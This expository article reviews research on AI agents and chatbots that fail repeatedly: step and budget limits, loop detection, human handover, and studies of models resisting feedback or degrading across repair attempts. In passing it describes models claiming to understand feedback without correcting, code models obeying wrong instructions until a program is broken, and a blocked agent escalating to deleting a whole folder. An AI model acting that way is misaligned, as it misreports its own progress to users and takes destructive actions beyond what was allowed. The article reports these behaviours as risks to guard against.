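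Popular frameworks offer limits on the number of steps or turns, but Hou and colleagues found that developers may leave these limits out, switch them off or put them in the wrong place. Suppose an agent can take at most 10 turns, and a second program checks its answer and restarts it until the answer is acceptable. The limit applies to each run, so the total number of turns has no limit. If the second program can start the agent at most 5 times, the total cannot exceed 50 turns.

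### Limits on steps, spending and repetition

Hou and colleagues recommend a limit on turns or steps for every run, limits and timeouts for retries, and a maximum size for the message history. They also want frameworks to set default budgets that cover the entire repeated path, so developers do not have to remember every limit.

A step limit alone does not control costs well, because the model reads a longer context at each step. If every step adds 500 tokens, the context contains 50,000 tokens after 100 steps, but the model has read about 2.5 million tokens in total. A budget for tokens or money limits total usage directly. It should also cover any other agents that the first one starts, because they could otherwise spend a lot while the first agent stayed within its own budget.

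A step limit has to be high enough for difficult tasks, so an agent can waste a lot of work before reaching it. Loop detection can stop the agent sooner. The simplest detector compares each failed call with earlier ones and stops the agent when it finds a match. In the file-saving example, stopping after the second identical failure would have prevented the last three calls.

A detector that compares calls character by character can miss repeats, because a model may write the same arguments in a different order. The detector should put the arguments in a standard order first, as Gumaan did when he counted repeats. It would still miss the blocked model that kept attaching new pieces of an error message to the same faulty call. A detector could also check whether anything relevant to the goal has changed, such as whether the file exists yet.

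Some repetition is legitimate. An agent waiting for a long calculation may check every minute whether it has finished and get the same result 20 times. A detector that stopped the agent after two identical results would make it useless for that task. The harness could instead check at a fixed interval until a deadline, and call the model again only when the calculation finishes or the deadline passes.

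Repeating an action that affects the outside world can do more harm than wasting money. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection breaks before the bank replies. The agent sees an error, but the payment may have gone through, and trying again could pay the bill twice. Before retrying, the harness should check whether the payment exists or, if the bank uses reference numbers to reject duplicates, give both attempts the same number.

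When an agent reaches a limit, the harness has to do something other than restart it. If the task matters, the harness can hand the problem to a person, who needs to see the goal, the actions that have taken effect, the call that failed and its error message. Someone told only that the agent has stopped would have to reconstruct all this. The person also needs the authority to change the task or to provide what the agent lacks, such as permission to write to a folder.

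Preventing exact repeats can make such a handover more urgent. Gumaan points out that an agent that keeps trying new actions after several failures may do more damage than one stuck on the same call. For example, an agent that repeats a failed request to delete a file does little harm, but if the harness blocks that request, the agent may try to delete the whole folder. He therefore considers it necessary to limit steps and require confirmation before actions with side effects, even when a harness prevents repetition.

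## Language models that are told their answer was wrong

An agent that avoids repeating a failed action can still fail in a new way each time. Similarly, when a user tells a language model that its answer was wrong, the model may apologise and give a different wrong answer.

*FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use feedback that is much better than most users could give. One model, the solver, answered a question. A second model had the correct answer and, for some tasks, the full worked solution. If the solver was wrong, the second model explained the mistake without revealing the correct answer. The solver then tried again with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in its context, for up to ten rounds.

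The solvers were three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested with and without extended thinking (reasoning at length before answering). GPT-4.1 mini gave the feedback. The nine tasks included competition maths, graduate-level science, general knowledge and five-digit multiplication.

Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers compared it with the accuracy of a solver that made full use of the feedback it received. After ten rounds, even the best models were 15% to 25% below this target on AIME 2024, a maths competition, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of science questions. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap there amounts to a handful of problems.

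Poor feedback explains a minority of the remaining failures. Another model sorted the failures by cause, and human checkers agreed with it 96% of the time. When Claude 3.7 with extended thinking was the solver, its failure to use clear and accurate feedback accounted for 63% to 100% of the unsolved questions, depending on the task.

On multiple-choice questions, the solvers often kept giving the one or two answers they had first chosen, even after being told these were wrong. If a question has four options, anyone who crosses off each rejected answer will be right by the fourth attempt, even without knowing the subject.

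### Why the solvers resisted

Jiang and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the models' resistance. Models were not noticeably more resistant on questions that needed more steps of reasoning, or on questions about well-known subjects, which the researchers identified by their Wikipedia page views. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so the questions themselves did not explain the resistance.

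The solver's confidence did predict resistance. The researchers sampled 50 answers to a question, grouped identical ones, and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. H is 0 if all the samples agree and 0.69 if they are split evenly between two answers. Where H was close to 0, the solvers corrected almost none of their initial errors. Where it was high, they corrected 40% to 80%. But the researchers took these samples after showing the solver the feedback. A solver that ignored the feedback and kept giving one answer would therefore count as confident, so the measure may partly describe the resistance instead of explaining it.

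When asked, the solvers responded more than 95% of the time that they understood the feedback, and about as often that they would update their beliefs, but they then failed to make the correction. A chatbot's statement that it understands its mistake is therefore poor evidence that its next answer will be better.

The researchers also tried to make two of the Llama models give more varied answers. They raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, by 0.15 each round. The answers became more varied but hardly more accurate, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Generating 25 answers each round, discarding any the model had already tried, and picking one of the rest at random helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

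### The declining value of repair attempts

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how quickly further attempts lose their value when a model repairs its own programs. They gave 18 models the 164 short Python tasks in a benchmark called HumanEval. Each model wrote a program and then had up to five attempts to repair it using the error messages. An appendix to *The Debugging Decay Index* defines effectiveness as the number of problems solved at an attempt divided by the number still unsolved before it. The researchers fitted this to an exponential curve:

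E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

Here E₀ is the share of problems solved on the first try, t is the number of repair attempts, and λ is the rate at which effectiveness declines, which means it halves every ln(2)/λ attempts. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, solved 83.5% of the problems on the first try and had a λ of 0.77. The curve predicts that its first repair attempt fixes 39% of the remaining problems, its second fixes 18% of those still left, and its third fixes 8%.

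The curve fitted 14 models well. By the second repair attempt, those models had lost 49% to 93% of their initial effectiveness. The curve fitted GPT-4, Code Llama and Llama 2 poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 94% of the problems immediately and the rest very soon after, so there was no decline to measure.

Adnan and Kuhn then tried a fresh start with nine of the models. Once a model was expected to have lost 50% or 80% of its effectiveness, they cleared its context and gave it only the original problem. The total number of attempts stayed at six. The last three columns of the table show the share of problems solved.

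| Model | Effectiveness lost per attempt | No fresh start | Fresh start at 50% | Fresh start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 62% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| CodeGemma | 61% | 66.5% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| Granite 3.3 | 61% | 82.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Phi-4 | 54% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Devstral | 47% | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |
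| Mistral | 41% | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37% | 94.2% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Codestral | 29% | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |

Of the other five models with a good fit, DeepSeek-Coder lost 38% per attempt, the reasoning version of Phi-4 lost 45%, Gemma 2 lost 53%, and two versions of GPT-3.5 lost 53% and 74%.

The decline could occur even if models do not get worse at repairing programs, because they tend to solve the easier problems first, which leaves harder ones for later attempts. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving half the problems at any attempt and a 5% chance of solving the other half. It would solve 32.5% of the problems at the first attempt, then 21%, 13% and 9% of those remaining at each later attempt, although its chance on each problem never changed.

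The fresh starts are better evidence that difficulty is not the only cause, because if it were, clearing the context would make no difference. Llama 3.1 solved 16 more problems with a fresh start, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 13 more. Gains of one or two problems could easily be chance, as could the one problem that Devstral and Codestral each lost with the earlier fresh start.

### Results for newer models

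The models in both studies date from 2023 to the first half of 2025. Later models solve more problems, but their repairs still seem to stall. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) reports that models repairing code without outside guidance fixed most of the recoverable problems in their first two passes. They then returned to the same places in the code and made similar changes. GPT-5.3 Codex fixed the most problems within two passes, while Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 had the most left to fix after five.

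More reasoning did not help most of these models. In some cases they used up their token allowance on reasoning before writing any code, so the result might differ with a larger allowance.

Repair can still be much better than giving up. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that repair with error messages improved the results of all seven models it tested, from Meta, Alibaba and Google. In an earlier study, repair sometimes made weaker models' results worse. The paper attributes the difference to better instruction-following in models from 2024 and 2025.

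*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared repairing a failed program with starting again, using code models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters that were allowed eight attempts. Starting again solved the most problems in the two smaller models and roughly tied with the best method in the largest. Showing the smaller models their own failed program with an uninformative message lowered their success rate by six to seven percentage points compared with starting again. Replacing that message with real feedback from running the program made no detectable difference.

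Only about half of the possible gain came in the first two attempts, so the paper's conclusion that it isn't worthwhile to allow more than about two seems too strong. If each attempt takes few resources and software can check the results, the other half may be worth pursuing.

### Why retries are not independent

Suppose an attempt fails 30% of the time. If three attempts are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. But if the failure rate rises to 80% after a failure, that probability falls to 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 80.8%. Reaching 97.3% would then take 12 attempts.

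Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, develops this into a model of contaminated context, in which a failed attempt stays in an agent's context and makes later errors more likely. A task has T steps, and the agent must get all of them right. The chance of an error at each step is ε₀ in a clean context and ε₁ after a failed attempt. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ at first and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ later. The probability of success within K attempts is

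p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

Yang applied this formula to figures published by Verdent, a company that makes a coding agent. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* covers 500 real software issues, of which the agent resolved 76.1% in one attempt and 81.2% within three. With three independent attempts, it would have resolved 98.6%. The formula gives 81.2% only if p₁, the chance that a retry succeeds, is 11.3%. If each task has eight steps, an error at any step is about seven times as likely on a retry as on the first attempt.

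Yang reports that the formula fits the data with an error below 0.001. But he calculated its one unknown, p₁, from the one figure he was trying to match, so the fit was bound to be almost perfect. Verdent describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but does not say that the failed attempts stayed in the agent's context.

Differences in difficulty between issues could produce the same figures without any contamination. If the agent always resolved 69.3% of the issues, had a 50% chance of resolving each of another 13.6% on every attempt, and never resolved the remaining 17.1%, it would also score 76.1% after one attempt and 81.2% after three.

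Yang's own comparison data suggest that task difficulty matters a great deal. The agent USEagent solved 33.2% of its tasks in one attempt and 49.5% within five, with each attempt starting fresh. If every attempt had an independent 33.2% chance of success, five attempts would have solved 86.7%. Yang attributes this gap to some tasks being harder than others, but the same explanation could apply to Verdent.

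A newer data set shows a similar pattern. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports three attempts at each of about 3,000 tasks that involve scientific software. The agent solved 383 tasks once, 326 twice and 129 all three times. If every task had been equally difficult and the attempts independent, it would have solved only about 12 tasks all three times, but many more at least once.

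Clearing the context can remove contamination, but it doesn't make a hard task easier. Yang estimates that clearing the context would let Verdent's agent resolve 21% more issues within three attempts. The estimate assumes that fresh attempts are independent. The USEagent figures contradict this, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

### When starting again helps

Yang recommends always clearing the context before a retry, and Adnan and Kuhn's results support this for some models. But deleting failed attempts made Gumaan's agent repeat itself more, because the agent used greedy decoding and restoring the earlier context led it to the same action. Some of the restarted models in Adnan and Kuhn's experiment must have written different programs, because an identical program would have failed the same tests again.

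A restart therefore needs something that changes the next attempt, such as random sampling, a different model or new information in the context, and the new attempt must have a reasonable chance of success. In the feedback experiment, raising the temperature produced new answers, but most of them were also wrong.

Even then, restarting makes sense only if a fresh attempt is more likely to succeed than a repair. The model's average success rate overstates the chance that a fresh attempt will succeed, because the failure is evidence that the problem is hard. In the example with two kinds of problem, the model solves 32.5% of problems at first, but a fresh attempt solves only 21% of those it has just failed, so a repair with a 30% chance of working would be better. This may be why fresh attempts had a clear advantage only in the smaller code models, which gained nothing detectable from the feedback.

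A restart also discards what the failure revealed. If a program crashed because a file was missing, a fresh attempt may fail for the same reason. The harness could add a short note about the missing file to the new context and leave out the failed program. An agent that has already changed files or sent messages also has to undo or allow for those actions, since clearing its context does not reverse them.

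### When the person is mistaken

People who ask for advice usually can't run tests on it. They often say only that it didn't work, which is much less useful than an explanation. Llama 4 Maverick reached about 47% on AIME when told only that its answer was wrong, and 73% when given an explanation of the mistake.

Jiang and colleagues also tried formatting the exchange as a conversation, which made little difference. By their description, however, they put the solver's answers in the user's turns and the feedback in the assistant's, the reverse of an ordinary chat. A chatbot may respond differently to a disappointed user.

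The person who objects may also be wrong. Jiang and colleagues challenged only incorrect answers and kept each correct one once the solver found it, so accuracy could not fall. A model that gave up its answer whenever anyone objected could do well in that experiment, but in use it would abandon correct advice.

The researchers cite other work in which misleading feedback led models into error. The full title of *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* describes a related failure, in which code models blindly obey incorrect instructions and damage a program beyond recovery. An instruction to change a program differs from doubt about a fact, but a model needs to be able to resist both.

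A chatbot that is usually right can lose accuracy by reconsidering its answers, even if it corrects a fair share of its errors. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a user asks "Are you sure?" every time. If it abandons 15% of its correct answers, it loses 12. It would then have to correct 12 of its 20 wrong answers, or 60%, to return to 80.

How far the chatbot should trust an objection depends on how well the user can tell right answers from wrong ones. If 20 out of 100 answers are wrong, and the user objects to 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, they will object to 18 wrong answers and 8 right ones. An answer they object to then has a 69% chance of being wrong, up from 20%. If they object to right and wrong answers equally often, an objection leaves the chance at 20%, however often they repeat it.

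A report that the advice failed is usually stronger evidence of a mistake than a statement of doubt, because the person has tried the advice and seen the result. But the advice may still have been correct if the person carried it out differently or the result needs more time to appear. The chatbot should check for both possibilities before it changes its answer.

### What to offer after a second failure

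Suppose someone's laptop won't connect to the internet at home. A chatbot tells them to re-enter the wifi password. When that fails, it suggests reinstalling the laptop's network software, which also fails. A third suggestion, such as resetting the network settings, would be a different answer but still be based on the assumption that the fault is in the laptop.

A more useful reply would offer a new hypothesis that explains both failures, such as a broken router, and propose a test whose result depends on which hypothesis is right. Here the person could try connecting a phone to the same wifi, which takes a minute and changes nothing on the laptop. If a broken router and a faulty laptop seem equally likely, and the phone would fail to connect 90% of the time with a broken router but only 5% of the time with a faulty laptop, a failure on the phone raises the probability that the router is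 to blame from 50% to about 95%.

A test like this can also settle a disagreement. If the person insists that the router is fine and the chatbot doubts it, neither has to concede until they have checked whether the phone connects.

Research on program repair supports the use of outside checks, with some reservations. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) argues that feedback should help because it exposes a program to outside criticism, such as a test, and not because the model sees its failed work again. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a failing test as an executable counterexample, a case that proves the program wrong. It also warns that tests written by a model can share the mistakes of the code they came with. Likewise, a chatbot that assumes the laptop is at fault may propose only tests of the laptop. The smallest code models gained little or nothing from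 accurate test results, so the model must also be capable of using them.

If the chatbot has no new hypothesis or no safe way to test one, it should refer the person to someone who can examine the problem, such as the internet provider. The referral should list what the person has tried and what happened, so that the provider doesn't suggest the same fixes again.

It is reasonable to change course after two failures, though two is not a proven limit. The repair experiments used problems with known answers, and failed attempts wasted only computing time. There is more reason to stop early when a person has to carry out each attempt. For example, someone whose rash has got worse after two recommended creams should see a doctor before trying a third.
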